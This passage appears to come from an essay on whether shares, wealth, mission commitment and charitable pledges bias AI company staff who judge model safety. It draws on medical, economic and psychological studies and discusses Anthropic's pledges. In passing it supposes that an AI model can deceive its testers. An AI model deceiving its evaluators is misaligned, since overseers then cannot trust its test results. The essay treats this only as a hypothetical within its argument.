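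Larger payments were associated with larger increases. The percentage rose 2.2 points, from 1.5% to 3.7%, among surgeons who received $500 or less, and 16.6 points, from 0.4% to 17.0%, among those who received more than $10,000. Payments more than 20 times as large were associated with an increase about 7.5 times as large. Surgeons are the doctors most likely to be in the top 1% of incomes, but if the payments caused these increases, money still influenced them.

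Part of the pattern may have an innocent explanation, because most of the payments covered training, and surgeons have to learn to use a robot before they can operate with it. Suppose a hospital buys a robot, the company pays for a surgeon's training trip, and she then starts using the machine. The payment comes before the change, but the hospital's purchase caused both. Loh and colleagues did not know which hospitals owned robots. They argued that training alone would not explain why larger sums went with greater use. But a surgeon who loves the robot may use it more and later earn thousands of dollars by teaching colleagues, so her enthusiasm could explain both the greater use and the larger sum.

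### Fees for treatment

Insurers pay doctors more for some treatments than for others, so doctors also have a financial interest in the treatments they choose. Fees don't come with free meals or a sales pitch, so research on fees shows more clearly how high earners respond to money itself.

Coey (2015), in *Physicians’ financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management*, compared treatment across private insurance plans that pay different amounts for the same service. Invasive treatment of heart attacks was more common under plans that paid more for it, even after Coey accounted for the diagnosis and for differences between providers. A heart attack is an emergency, so fees appear to affect serious decisions as well as routine ones.

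Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians’ Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, studied how care changed after Medicare merged many of its fee-setting regions in 1997. The merger raised fees in some areas and lowered them in others for reasons unrelated to local patients. On average, a 2% rise in fees led to 3% more care. Fees affected elective procedures such as cataract surgery much more than care that leaves doctors less choice, so money seems to have had the most influence where the medical case was open to judgment.

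We might take this as proof that γ is low for high earners, but a short calculation shows that it isn't. Suppose a doctor has income Y and earns a fee f for each operation. One more operation then adds this much to her utility:

f × Y^(−γ)

A higher fee makes the operation pay more, but it also makes the doctor richer, so each dollar means less to her. If Medicare supplies a fraction m of her income, a 2% rise in its fees changes the value of another operation by approximately

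2% × (1 − γ × m)

If all her income came from Medicare (m = 1), she would respond to higher fees by operating more only if γ were below 1. If a quarter of it came from Medicare, she would operate more for any γ below 4. So when doctors provide more care after a fee rise, we can infer that money still has some value to them, but not whether γ is closer to 1 or to 3.

Gottlieb and colleagues found that physicians past their peak earning years, who have had decades to save, put off retirement when their earnings unexpectedly rose. If they already had all the money they wanted, better pay would have given them no reason to stay, and the extra income could even have let them leave sooner. This is evidence that money still affects how long well-off people work, though it doesn't show that money biases what they believe about a patient.

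A clinic may respond to higher fees by staying open longer and treating patients who had been waiting for operations they needed, so extra care does not necessarily reflect bias either.

### Does a doctor's own wealth change the response?

The most direct test of the wealth argument would compare doctors who receive the same payment but differ in wealth. None of the studies above does this. Newham and Valente knew the typical household income in a doctor's area, but not what the doctor earned or owned. Huang and colleagues compared physicians by age, sex, specialty and type of practice, but not by income or debt. Gottlieb and colleagues had physicians' incomes from tax records, but they studied earnings and work, not gifts from companies.

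Age is an available but poor substitute for wealth. In the research on surgical robots, surgeons who received payments were 47 years old on average, and those who never did were 53. Younger surgeons have had less time to save, so this fits the idea that people with less money are more willing to accept payments. It would fit equally well if younger surgeons were keener to learn a new technique, or if companies preferred to train people with long careers ahead of them. The comparison also covers only who received a payment, not how strongly they responded to it.

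Comparing specialties does not help much in judging whether richer doctors respond less to money. Surgeons are richer than primary care doctors, but they also choose between operations rather than drugs, and the companies that market to them offer different things.

### What cheap meals imply about wealth

The research on meals is the best evidence from medicine against the wealth argument. For a doctor with $2 million, $30 a year in meals is 0.0015% of her wealth. If the meals change what she prescribes, it can hardly be because she wants the money. Something else about the gift must matter, such as a feeling that she owes the giver, and wealth would not remove that. This counts against the wealth argument's third premise, that equity biases people only through what the money is worth to them.

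Defenders can reply that a doctor may prescribe a drug because of what she learned about it over lunch, not because of the meal itself. Newham and Valente explain that payments usually accompany a visit from a sales representative. The finding about subsidized patients also fits this explanation, since a doctor who has just heard about a good but expensive drug would sensibly offer it first to people who don't have to pay for it. None of the research on meals separates the effect of the food from the effect of the conversation.

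If this reply is right, the meals are weak evidence that gifts create bias, and even weaker evidence that shares do, since shares don't come with a sales talk. But it would not mean that wealth protects against bias. A doctor who hears mainly from one company gets a selective account of the evidence however rich she is, and AI staff hear their own company's view of its models every working day.

Another possibility is that doctors see a lunch as a first step toward larger payments. Over ten years, the median doctor received $48 from companies, but the top 0.1% of orthopedic surgeons averaged more than $4.8 million, according to *Ask a Doctor a Question*. A doctor who hopes to become a paid speaker may want to please a company long before it pays her much. But the expected sum is small for most doctors. For example, a 1% chance of earning $25,000 is worth $250, less than 0.1% of an average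 physician's yearly income.

Defenders can also say that a high income is not a fortune, so research on doctors cannot show how someone with $50 million would behave. This is a good answer to the research on fees and large payments. A surgeon with a mortgage and three children may still want another $10,000 very much, and we can learn little from her response about people who no longer need to work. It is a much weaker answer to the research on meals, because $20 is trivial to someone with either $2 million or $50 million.

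A more serious limit is that doctors often give up very little by giving in to a company. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* notes that most research has looked at choices between drugs that work about equally well. A doctor who picks one of two good drugs because she likes the sales representative may harm nobody's health, though someone pays the higher price. She might well resist the same influence if she thought a patient would die. However, Loh and colleagues cite evidence on more harmful choices, including a finding that oncologists who accepted payments were nearly 20% more likely to prescribe drugs that guidelines did not recommend or that offered little value.

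At an AI company, deciding whether an alarming test had a fault, or whether to run it a third time, can be like a doctor's choice between two statins, where both options look reasonable. Releasing a model that one believes could kill people is a very different decision. The evidence from medicine suggests that a weak influence would have most effect when both options look reasonable.

The effect of small gifts on prescribing also weakens the earlier argument that equity matters little because one employee's judgment usually barely moves the share price. The employee with $50 million in that example lost about $4,500 by recommending extra testing. In Newham and Valente's data, the mean yearly total for meals was $66. At γ = 1, the employee's loss matters to him about 2.7 times as much as $66 of meals matters to the doctor with $2 million. The ratio falls to about 1.2 at γ = 1.26 and reaches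 1 when γ is a little above 1.3. If gifts averaging $66 a year can change prescribing by about 5%, a loss that looks negligible may still affect an employee's judgment. The comparison is rough because a meal is a personal favor, and an employee may find a loss he never sees easier to ignore than a colleague who has been kind to him.

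## Does commitment to a mission protect judgment?

Someone who still wants more money could judge an AI model fairly if she cared more about its effects on the world. According to the argument from mission, many AI staff are like this. This argument has an advantage over the argument from wealth because it doesn't depend on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. It depends only on whether commitment pulls people toward the truth when money pulls them away from it.

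### Altruistic physicians and their patients

If the argument is right, people who care more about others should do better work when good work conflicts with their own interests. Casalino, Kariv and colleagues (2024) tested this among 250 American cardiologists and primary care doctors in *Physician Altruism and Spending, Hospital Admissions, and Emergency Department Visits*. In an online game, each doctor divided real money between themselves and an anonymous stranger 25 times. The exchange rate varied, so giving up a dollar sometimes gave the stranger more than a dollar and sometimes less. The software picked one round at random and paid both people what the doctor had chosen in it. Doctors who kept everything earned $156 on average. The invitation described a study of decision-making and did not mention altruism.

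The researchers fitted each doctor's choices to a utility function, with s for the money she kept and o for the money the stranger got:

u = [α × s^ρ + (1−α) × o^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight she gives her own payoff, and ρ measures how she responds when giving becomes cheaper. At α = 1 she cares only about herself, and at α = 0.5 she cares equally about herself and the stranger. Casalino and colleagues called a doctor altruistic only if her α was significantly below 0.5, meaning that she put the stranger first. By this test 45 of the doctors (18%) were altruistic, compared with 5% of a sample of the US population. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* (2022), an earlier paper by Li, Casalino and colleagues that used the same game, also found that physicians were more altruistic on average than other highly educated high earners.

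The researchers then examined the Medicare records of the doctors' 7,626 patients. The last column of the table shows results adjusted for differences in the doctors, their practices and their patients.

| Outcome in 2019 | Patients of altruistic doctors | Patients of other doctors | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially preventable hospital admission | 2.1% | 2.6% | Odds ratio 0.60 |
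| Potentially preventable emergency visit | 2.9% | 3.7% | Odds ratio 0.63 |
| Average spending | $9,514 | $8,903 | 9.3% lower |

All three adjusted differences were statistically significant, but none of the unadjusted ones were, and unadjusted spending was higher for the altruistic doctors' patients. The numbers are also small. Of the altruistic doctors' patients, 34 had a preventable admission, and about 41 would have at the other doctors' rate. When Casalino and colleagues used a looser definition of altruism, which classed 85 doctors as altruistic, no difference was significant. When they treated altruism as a matter of degree, the estimates were similar but again not significant.

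This is encouraging but fragile evidence that altruistic doctors do better work. It is weaker evidence that they resist bias, because their work may be better on account of the extra time they spend with each patient.

### Honest recruits and lower pay

Commitment could also protect a profession by attracting honest people to it. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested this in Denmark, which has one of the world's least corrupt governments. They surveyed 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, who commonly choose between public administration and better-paid private work.

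The students played 40 rounds of the mind game described earlier, with an on-screen die, and earned about 33 cents each time they claimed a correct guess. If Y is the number of correct guesses a student claimed, the estimated share of rounds in which the student cheated is

6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6)

An honest student would expect about 7 correct guesses out of 40, which gives a cheat rate of roughly zero, while a student who claimed all 40 would have a cheat rate of 100%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two job choices had an average cheat rate of 36%, or about 19 claimed correct guesses. The other students averaged 46%, or about 22.

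Students who gave more to charity in another part of the survey cheated less and were more likely to want public-sector jobs. The opposite was true of students who cared most about wages. Charitable giving and concern about wages together explained about 30% of the relationship between honesty and career choice.

This supports the argument that commitment to a mission protects judgment, but the groups overlapped a great deal, and even the students who hoped to become public servants cheated in more than a third of the rounds. The game also measures only deliberate lying for money, and a student who never lies about a die roll might still find it easy to believe what suits her.

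Low government pay seems to be part of the reason honest Danish students were more likely to want government jobs. Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between their favorite public and private jobs at nine different pay gaps, and found that higher public wages would attract more of the dishonest ones. Public service doesn't attract honest people everywhere, though. Research in India with the same kind of game found that dishonest students were more likely to want government jobs.

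Anthropic's first employees, who joined before its success was assured, resemble the Danish students who accepted lower pay. A recruit in 2026 could expect shares worth millions of dollars. If the Danish result applies to Anthropic, the company should now attract more people who care about money, as Amodei reportedly feared, even though its founding mission is the same.

People drawn by money or ambition may still do the job well. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* reports an experiment in Zambia's national recruitment drive for a new government health job. Recruits attracted by a civil service career were more skilled and ambitious than those attracted by "doing good", and they delivered more services and produced better health outcomes. An AI company that hired only for devotion to its mission might miss some of its best safety testers.

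### Founders who favor higher taxes

Political opinions are another test of whether successful people's convictions follow their financial interests. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) reports a February 2017 survey of technology company founders and chief executives. Of the 4,245 people contacted, 691 replied, and the paper analyzes the roughly 600 from the United States, most of whom were millionaires.

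Most of the founders supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year (83%) and universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes (82%). But most also thought it was too hard to fire workers (82%) and wanted labor unions to have less influence (74%, compared with 18% of Democratic donors). Asked to choose among four combinations of views, 60% of the founders said that government should tax the wealthy to fund social programs but should not tightly regulate business, compared with 35% of Democratic donors and 21% of Republican donors.

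The founders' support for the taxes is only weak evidence that they weren't just protecting their money. Supporting a tax in a survey doesn't require paying it, and a tax on high incomes would also fall on a founder's rivals. Founders may have opposed regulation because it can stop them from running their companies as they like, even if they are generous with money.

Broockman and colleagues ran several tests to see whether self-interest explained the opposition to regulation:

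- Half the founders said whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand is high, and 93% said it was. The other half answered the same question about florists raising prices on a holiday, and 96% said that was fair. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the general public thought the florists were being unfair.
- Founders were about as likely to want less influence for public sector unions (72%) as for private sector unions (76%), although public sector unions have less effect on their companies.
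- Founders objected more to regulation of the technology industry than to regulation of business in general, but Democratic donors made the same distinction.
- Computer science students at Stanford were already less favorable to regulation than college-educated Democrats in the general public, while biology students there resembled the founders less.

Most founders therefore seem to sincerely believe in markets, and many may have done so before they owned anything. But Broockman told Stanford Graduate School of Business that self-interest surely explained some of their views. The students may also have been thinking about the companies they hoped to start.

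These findings make it harder to accuse founders of inventing principles that suit them. But they also show that someone can sincerely believe in a principle and profit from it. A founder who has always distrusted regulation feels no inner conflict that would alert her when a new rule would help the public but hurt her company. The same could be true of an AI researcher who has always believed that careful companies should build the technology first. Her willingness to pay more tax or give money away is little evidence that she would recognize when her own company should stop.

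### When good works become an excuse

A mission might even make people behave worse. Moral licensing means allowing oneself worse conduct because one has done, or belongs to, something good. An employee might reason that a careful company can safely skip one test, or that she deserves the benefit of the doubt after years of badly paid safety research. She could reason this way without saying it aloud or even thinking it explicitly.

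List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 people for real work to test how an employer's good works affect workers' conduct. When they told workers about those good works, 24% more of them shirked their main duties. Chicago Booth described another experiment in which List and Momeni moved part of temporary online workers' pay into charitable spending. Cheating on a transcription task rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of the wage, and by 53% when they redirected 29%.

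Both percentages are increases relative to the original level of cheating, so they don't mean that half the workers cheated. Resentment over lower pay could also explain the result of the second experiment. The first experiment is better evidence for licensing, but its workers had taken a short job, not joined a cause. An employee who has organized her life around AI safety may see careless work as a betrayal of it. Attempts to repeat laboratory findings on moral licensing have had mixed results, so the effect may be smaller or less general than it appears here.

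In a related experiment, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein surveyed 301 American doctors in training, people with a real vocation (*Effect of Reminders of Personal Sacrifice and Suggested Rationalizations on Residents' Self-Reported Willingness to Accept Gifts*, 2010). One group was asked straight away about gifts from drug companies, and 22% found them acceptable. A second group first answered questions about the sacrifices they had made to become doctors, and 48% found the gifts acceptable. A third group answered the same questions about sacrifice and was also asked whether hard conditions and stagnant pay might justify taking gifts. Most of them rejected that justification, yet 60% found the gifts acceptable.

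These differences are large for such a small prompt, though the doctors were stating an opinion and did not receive any gifts. The experiment is relevant to AI staff because working for a mission often reminds people of their sacrifices. Some early employees gave up secure careers, many work long hours, and some believe they are carrying a burden for everyone else. An employee who thinks about what she has given up may come to see her shares as fair compensation, and so stop seeing them as a conflict of interest.

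### Coming to believe one's own side

Moral licensing requires some awareness that an action is questionable. A deeply committed person may never see the action as questionable, because her commitment can change what she believes.

Psychotherapy researchers have long studied this problem. Many who test a therapy also developed it, trained in it or argued for it in print. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Thomas Munder and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between a researcher's allegiance to a therapy and how well that therapy did in the trial. This correlation, called the allegiance effect, is moderate, equivalent to about 7% of the variation in results.

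The correlation doesn't prove bias, because a therapist who has seen a treatment work has good reason to believe in it and may deliver it more skillfully than a rival method. Munder and colleagues also found that the correlation was stronger in meta-analyses whose authors believed in allegiance bias, so that belief may have influenced their results. Still, the possible bias matters here because people can want a therapy to succeed without owning shares in it. A safety researcher who invented a method for controlling AI models may be just as eager to see it pass its tests.

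Experiments on debaters make it easier to separate cause from effect. *Self-Persuasion*, by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022), studied international competitions that randomly assigned experienced debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters' factual beliefs moved toward whatever helped their assigned side, and they became more confident in its position. The shift was smaller than in earlier laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides, and also when the researchers made the rewards for accurate answers ten times as large.

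The organizers assigned the sides at random, so the debaters could not have chosen them out of conviction. If people begin to believe a case they were randomly assigned an hour earlier, AI staff may well come to believe one that they make for years to recruits, regulators and worried friends. AI staff also choose their side, so they probably start with a stronger belief in it. The effect may be weaker for safety staff, though, because they don't have to win as debaters do. A company could use the same effect by assigning some employees to argue that a model is dangerous.

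### When money and mission recommend the same choice

The usual argument for working at a careful AI company is that other companies will build powerful AI whatever happens, so it is better if at least one of the leaders is careful. In the post about his move to Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that such a company is unusually well placed to study the most advanced models and publish what it learns, show the industry how to test for danger, and support sensible regulation. To keep doing these things, it must stay near the front, which takes enormous amounts of computing power. On this argument, commercial success serves the mission by paying for that computing power.

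A small model shows why this matters. Suppose an employee is advising on whether to release a new model now. Let

- B be the good she thinks the company will do with the extra revenue and influence
- H be the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous
- p be the probability that it is
- E be what the rise in her shares is worth to her
- k be how much she cares about the world relative to herself.

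She will favor release if

k × B + E > k × p × H

Dividing by k × H gives the highest probability of danger that she will accept:

p* = B/H + E/(k × H)

Suppose B is 10, H is 1,000 and E is 1. If k is 1, she accepts a risk of up to 1.1%, and her shares account for 0.1 points of that. If she cares ten times as much about the world, so that k is 10, the limit falls to 1.01%, and her shares account for 0.01 points. Her greater commitment removes nine-tenths of the direct effect of her shares, as the argument from mission implies.

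The other 1% comes from her estimate of the good the company will do. It doesn't depend on k, because caring more about the world increases the weight she gives that good as much as the weight she gives the harm. If the true value of B is 2, she should accept a risk of only 0.2%. However deeply she cares, she will accept about five times that risk, and giving up her shares would hardly reduce it.

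Her shares may also have affected her estimate of B. Over several years, an employee who would profit from the company's growth, and whose friends work there, has many chances to favor the more flattering view of the company's role. By the time she judges a particular model, that view feels like part of her mission, and she can search her motives honestly and find only concern for the world. This could explain how the employee who replied under Carlsmith's post accurately reported not noticing any thoughts about equity, yet was wrong about its influence.

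Commitment to a mission can protect judgment when it conflicts with financial interest. A physician who could profit from an unnecessary operation has a reason not to perform it if she is committed to her patient. But when staff at an AI company believe growth serves safety, the choice they think best for the mission is often also the one that makes them money, so their commitment doesn't counteract the financial bias.

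None of this shows that staff have overestimated B. If a careful company really does a great deal of good, its staff are right to want it to grow and may be right to accept some risk for that. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be, and he acknowledged that it might also intensify the race and speed up dangerous development. But B depends on what would happen if the company slowed down or had never existed, which nobody can observe. Honest, well-informed people could therefore reach almost any estimate of B, and without feedback to correct them, motivated reasoning can easily influence their estimates.

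### Would commitment make staff stop?

Defenders of the mission can reply that an employee who cares about the world also has a reason to stop. If the evidence raises her estimate of p from 0.5% to 5%, she should oppose release whatever the effect on her shares, while a colleague who only wants money would not. She might also resign or speak out, accepting losses that someone who was merely well paid would refuse. Financial loss will deter her less the more she cares.

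Commitment to the mission protects judgment when the danger is clear and concerns one particular model. An employee who learns that a safeguard has failed can oppose the release without giving up her belief in the company, and she may even see the delay as proof of its good character. In such cases, commitment might protect her judgment better than any rule about shares.

Commitment to a mission protects judgment less well when the evidence suggests that the whole technology is more dangerous than people thought. If the company's AI model can deceive its testers, rivals' models probably can too. Someone who believes that rivals will press on regardless will then see even more need for a careful company at the front. In the model, B rises along with H. If both double, the acceptable risk is still 1%, and she now feels that the work is more urgent. Alarming news can therefore make the person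 who takes it most seriously more convinced that the work should continue.

That isn't necessarily a mistake, since danger can make careful developers more valuable. But no level of general danger would count against the company unless staff also changed their minds about its rivals. Carlsmith argued that the benefits of developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, do not currently justify the risk. He thought the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may do it anyway, so he supported international restraint and thought AI companies could help bring it about.

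He also wished he were more confident that Anthropic would leave the race on its own if that became the right choice. In a footnote, he said he was wary of any case for the company that relied on it acting well at a significant, and especially a crippling, cost to its business. He was about to join the company when he wrote this. He expected commitment to the mission to produce good actions when they did little harm to the business, but was less sure it would when the harm was serious.

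The first commenter under the post, Michael Dickens, asked what conditions would make it right to drop out. His question tests the reply, because a commitment to stop "when the evidence turns" means little if nobody has said what that evidence would look like. Staff who choose the conditions in advance don't yet know which result they will be hoping for. If they wait, they will have to judge the evidence when their colleagues, pride and shares all give them reasons to prefer one reading of it.

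Companies have tried to set some conditions in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Critics accused the company of quietly weakening parts of the policy, including a requirement to protect its models from theft by some of its own employees. Carlsmith had not examined these complaints in detail and thought the changes could have been reasonable. But he took them as a reminder of how little we can rely on voluntary policies that a company can revise, especially as competition increases. A sincere employee may approve each revision because she trusts the people who propose it.

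### Sincere people who share one error

Even if every employee were honest and cared deeply about the world, the company could still be wrong about its own value, because people who think it does harm mostly don't work there.

Suppose the company's true effect on the world is −1, on a scale where negative numbers mean more harm than good. A thousand sincere, well-informed people each estimate the effect, and their estimates are normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. About 159 of them will conclude that the company does more good than harm. If only those people join, the staff's average estimate will be about +0.5. The staff will overrate the company even though nobody lied or reasoned from self-interest, because only people who erred in its favor joined.

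An interview question about money can't correct this, because all 1,000 people were sincere. Colleagues checking one another's thinking wouldn't help much either. They would find wide agreement among intelligent people with good motives, and might reasonably take it as evidence that they were right. To judge how much that agreement meant, they would need to know what the other 841 people thought.

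The process can continue after hiring. Staff who grow more worried about the company are more likely to leave, and each departure makes those who remain a little more confident on average. This can happen even if managers neither fire nor dislike critics. An interviewer who looks for "culture fit" may also select people who share her view of the company while thinking she is choosing pleasant colleagues.

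If staff at several competing laboratories each believe that their own employer is the most likely to use powerful AI well, at most one group is right, though the others may be just as sincere. This suggests that such errors are common in at least part of the industry.

Real hiring is more complicated than the example and can let in some disagreement. Some people join a company they think is harmful because they expect to do good inside it. Carlsmith said his decision to join Anthropic did not depend on the company being good for the world overall, provided his own work there was. He also believed he was much more worried than the typical employee about AI escaping human control, and Anthropic hired him after he had written about that danger for years.

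He nonetheless worried about the same problem. Anthropic was attracting so much of the AI safety community that he feared its members would come to think alike and be less willing to criticize the company. He had also heard complaints of groupthink and of overconfidence that the company would put safety before business, though he found these hard to judge from outside. He planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, but he would not promise to resist his new colleagues' opinions, since some might be right. That attitude is sensible, but it could also lead a newcomer to adopt an error his colleagues share.

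Selling shares or accepting only cash would not remove this kind of error. Hiring people who are less attached to the mission might, because they have less reason to believe that the company's success is good for the world. Anthropic's search for recruits with more ordinary business backgrounds could have that effect. But if those recruits resemble the Danish students, the ones who come for the pay are also more willing to be dishonest for it, so the company would reduce one bias but increase another. People who studied the company closely and turned down a job there may be better able to notice the shared error, but they don't see the safety tests.

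## Does promising shares to charity remove the interest in their price?

An employee who has promised her shares to charity still has a reason to want a high share price if she cares about the charity, because the charity will receive more. She can say, though, that she won't get rich by calling a dangerous model safe. The promise is also better evidence of her motives than anything she could say in an interview, because keeping it costs her money.

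### What founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which came to $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press story on KSL. They are free to change their minds. Canelakes (2026) drew attention to the terms of this promise in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

Other employees can make a matched pledge, a promise to give shares to charity to which the company adds shares of its own. The terms depend on when the person joined:

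- Earlier hires could pledge up to half of their equity, and the company adds three shares for each share they give.
- Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each.

Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* quotes the matching plan, which gives the one-for-one match to people whose offer letters came on or after May 17, 2024. Most of today's staff joined after that date. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’* reports that about half of all employees take part in the program.

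TechCrunch estimated that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. That is about $2.30 from the company for every dollar from staff, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged money has the three-to-one match. These estimates correspond to a price of about $95 a share. At the offer price of $83, the combined total would fall from $76 billion to about $66 billion.

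Accounts differ on whether staff have to keep their promises. The Anthropic employee who replied under Carlsmith's post called their own pledge legally binding, while UA.News noted that the total donated depends on whether employees fulfill their commitments. Both can be right, because an employee can break a binding promise or leave before the pledged shares vest. Some confusion may come from the Giving What We Can Pledge, a separate promise to donate at least 10% of one's income. Several Anthropic leaders have signed it, and it has no legal force, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Matched staff pledges probably bind the people who make them and the founders' pledges probably do not, though the evidence about staff comes mainly from one person.

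Pledging shares to charity also brings voting power. Anthropic has created Class E shares for employees, which carry votes on certain special matters but no claim on profits. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees get them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity. These votes therefore go mostly to the people whose favorite charities would gain most from a high share price.

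### What a matched pledge does to the stake

Suppose three employees each have $40 million in vested shares. An earlier hire pledges half, a later hire pledges a quarter, and the third employee pledges nothing. The table shows what happens if the share price then falls by 20%.

| | No pledge | Later hire | Earlier hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged | $0 | $10 million | $20 million |
| Shares the company adds | $0 | $10 million | $60 million |
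| Total for charity | $0 | $20 million | $80 million |
| Shares the employee keeps | $40 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Charities' loss from the fall | $0 | $4 million | $16 million |
| Employee's own loss | $8 million | $6 million | $4 million |

The earlier hire's pledge halves her own loss from $8 million to $4 million, but her charities lose $16 million, which brings the total to $20 million. She will mind the charities' loss more than her own if she values a dollar for them at more than 25 cents for herself. The later hire will do so only if she values a dollar for her charities at more than $1.50 for herself.

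Her own loss may not matter any less to her either, because each dollar she keeps becomes more valuable to her as she gives shares away. If she has no other wealth, a 20% fall in the share price matters as much after the pledge as before it at γ = 1, and twice as much at γ = 2. With $5 million in other savings, it would matter about 11% less at γ = 1 and slightly more at γ = 1.26. So if wealth protects judgment because γ is high, giving half of it away should weaken that protection.

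Unlike a pledge, a completed gift can end a charity's dependence on Anthropic's share price, because the charity can sell the shares. Protos reported that some employees donated shares in August 2026 and that the company matched them with about 28 million of its own, at a cost of $2 billion. But KSL noted that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time. If the fund keeps the shares, the donor's future grants will still depend on their price.

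Generosity can even lead people to increase their exposure to the share price. According to the employee who commented on Carlsmith's post, many colleagues who could sell shares early probably used the proceeds to exercise more stock options, which for tax reasons could greatly increase how much they could later give. That is a reasonable plan for someone who expects the price to rise, but it makes more of what they hope to give depend on one company.

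Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL. Transferring the shares removes the private gain far more convincingly than promising to donate them. But the nonprofit's budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's value unless it sells the shares.

### Why charitable money keeps its value

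People run out of urgent uses for their own money much sooner than they run out of people to help. The first few million dollars might buy an employee a house and an early retirement, and the next few million might buy things she wants less. If she gives the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, the thousandth family to receive it may need it as much as the first.

We can make this more precise. Suppose the charities in some field already receive T dollars a year, and the good they do rises with the logarithm of their total funding. A gift of g dollars then adds

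ln((T + g)/T), which is approximately g/T when g is much smaller than T

Doubling the gift therefore almost doubles the good it does. If the field receives $1 billion, a gift of $40 million does 1.98 times as much good as a gift of $20 million. Someone with $2 million would value gaining $40 million for herself only 1.27 times as much as gaining $20 million, at γ = 1. Both calculations use the same logarithmic formula, but the results differ because the gift is small compared with the charities' existing funding, while the personal gain is large compared with her savings.

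This near-linear value weakens the argument that wealth protects staff from bias. An employee may be too rich to want more money for herself, yet still want the share price to rise because the next million she donates would do about as much good as the last.

One objection is that the founders' gifts would be large. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, held about 241 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Her 80% pledge therefore came to about $16 billion, roughly twice what Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has directed since 2014. If she gave it all to the same causes, the second $8 billion would probably do noticeably less good than the first.

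Ordinary employees' gifts also add up, because colleagues may give to similar charities at about the same time. Transformer reported the reasoning of Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, that if a great deal of money will soon reach the charities you care about, your dollars are worth more now. This implies that a dollar is worth less once the others have given. A rise in the share price increases everyone's gifts together, so the extra money arrives when the charities need it least.

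Charities may also struggle to spend sudden wealth well. GiveDirectly needs recipients to have mobile phones, and KSL described how it has been building a supply chain to provide many more. Research organizations may find it harder to expand, since they need experienced people and good projects as well as money.

These objections show that each extra dollar given to charity can do less good as the total grows, but they don't show that its value falls as fast as that of a dollar kept for personal use. Near-linear value remains a good assumption for one employee with tens of millions who can choose among many causes, but not for a founder, or for all the staff together if they support the same few organizations.

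A pledge also changes the earlier calculation of how much risk a committed employee would accept. There, E was what a rise in her shares was worth to her, and its influence shrank as she cared more about the world. The good her donations would do is instead part of B, the benefit she expects from the company's success. If donations add 1 to a B of 10, and the possible harm is 1,000, the risk she accepts because of B rises from 1% to 1.1%. This increase doesn't shrink if she cares ten times as much about the world.

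An evaluator who has promised her shares to a malaria net charity might be right to count that money as a benefit when deciding whether the company should grow. But it has no bearing on whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon, and thinking about how many children her shares could save gives her a strong and admirable reason to hope that the model can't.

### The stake that colleagues share

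The employee who replied under Carlsmith's post said their own shares added little to this bias. They said that even without those shares, their colleagues' much larger holdings would give them 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

If the earlier hire cares how much the charities receive and not who gives it, refusing her shares would barely change her reasons for wanting a high price. Her $80 million is about 0.1% of the $76 billion that staff and the company may give. Even if only a tenth of that money went to causes she values, her $80 million would be about 1% of that tenth.

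But this is an argument that giving up equity would do little good, not that the employee is impartial. By the same reasoning, a colleague paid entirely in cash would have almost the same charitable stake in the share price. Even if a company stopped granting shares to its safety staff, they could still hope for a high price for the sake of the causes they share with everyone else.

The shared stake also undermines the earlier argument that equity has little effect on ordinary staff because one person rarely moves the share price much. In that example, an employee whose recommendation took $100 million off the company's value lost only about $4,500. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Anthropic has said roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", including a company fund as well as the pledges. If so, the same recommendation would cost those good causes about $20 million, more than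 4,000 times the employee's own loss.

Few people would feel that $20 million as strongly as a personal loss. Donors often enjoy being the one who gives, which economists call warm glow, and an employee who has chosen a charity and met the people it helps may care especially about her own gift. The more she does, the less her colleagues' pledges bias her, but the more her own pledge biases her beyond what the 99% figure implies. The employee's argument works best for someone who doesn't care who gives, and that person has the largest shared stake.

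The argument also leaves out the shares that staff keep. The employee expected to donate most of the half they had not pledged, and had thought about irrevocably committing everything. They saw this mainly as a way to show others that at least one employee did not have this bias, and doubted it would much improve their own judgment. But until employees commit their remaining shares, they can still spend the money on themselves.

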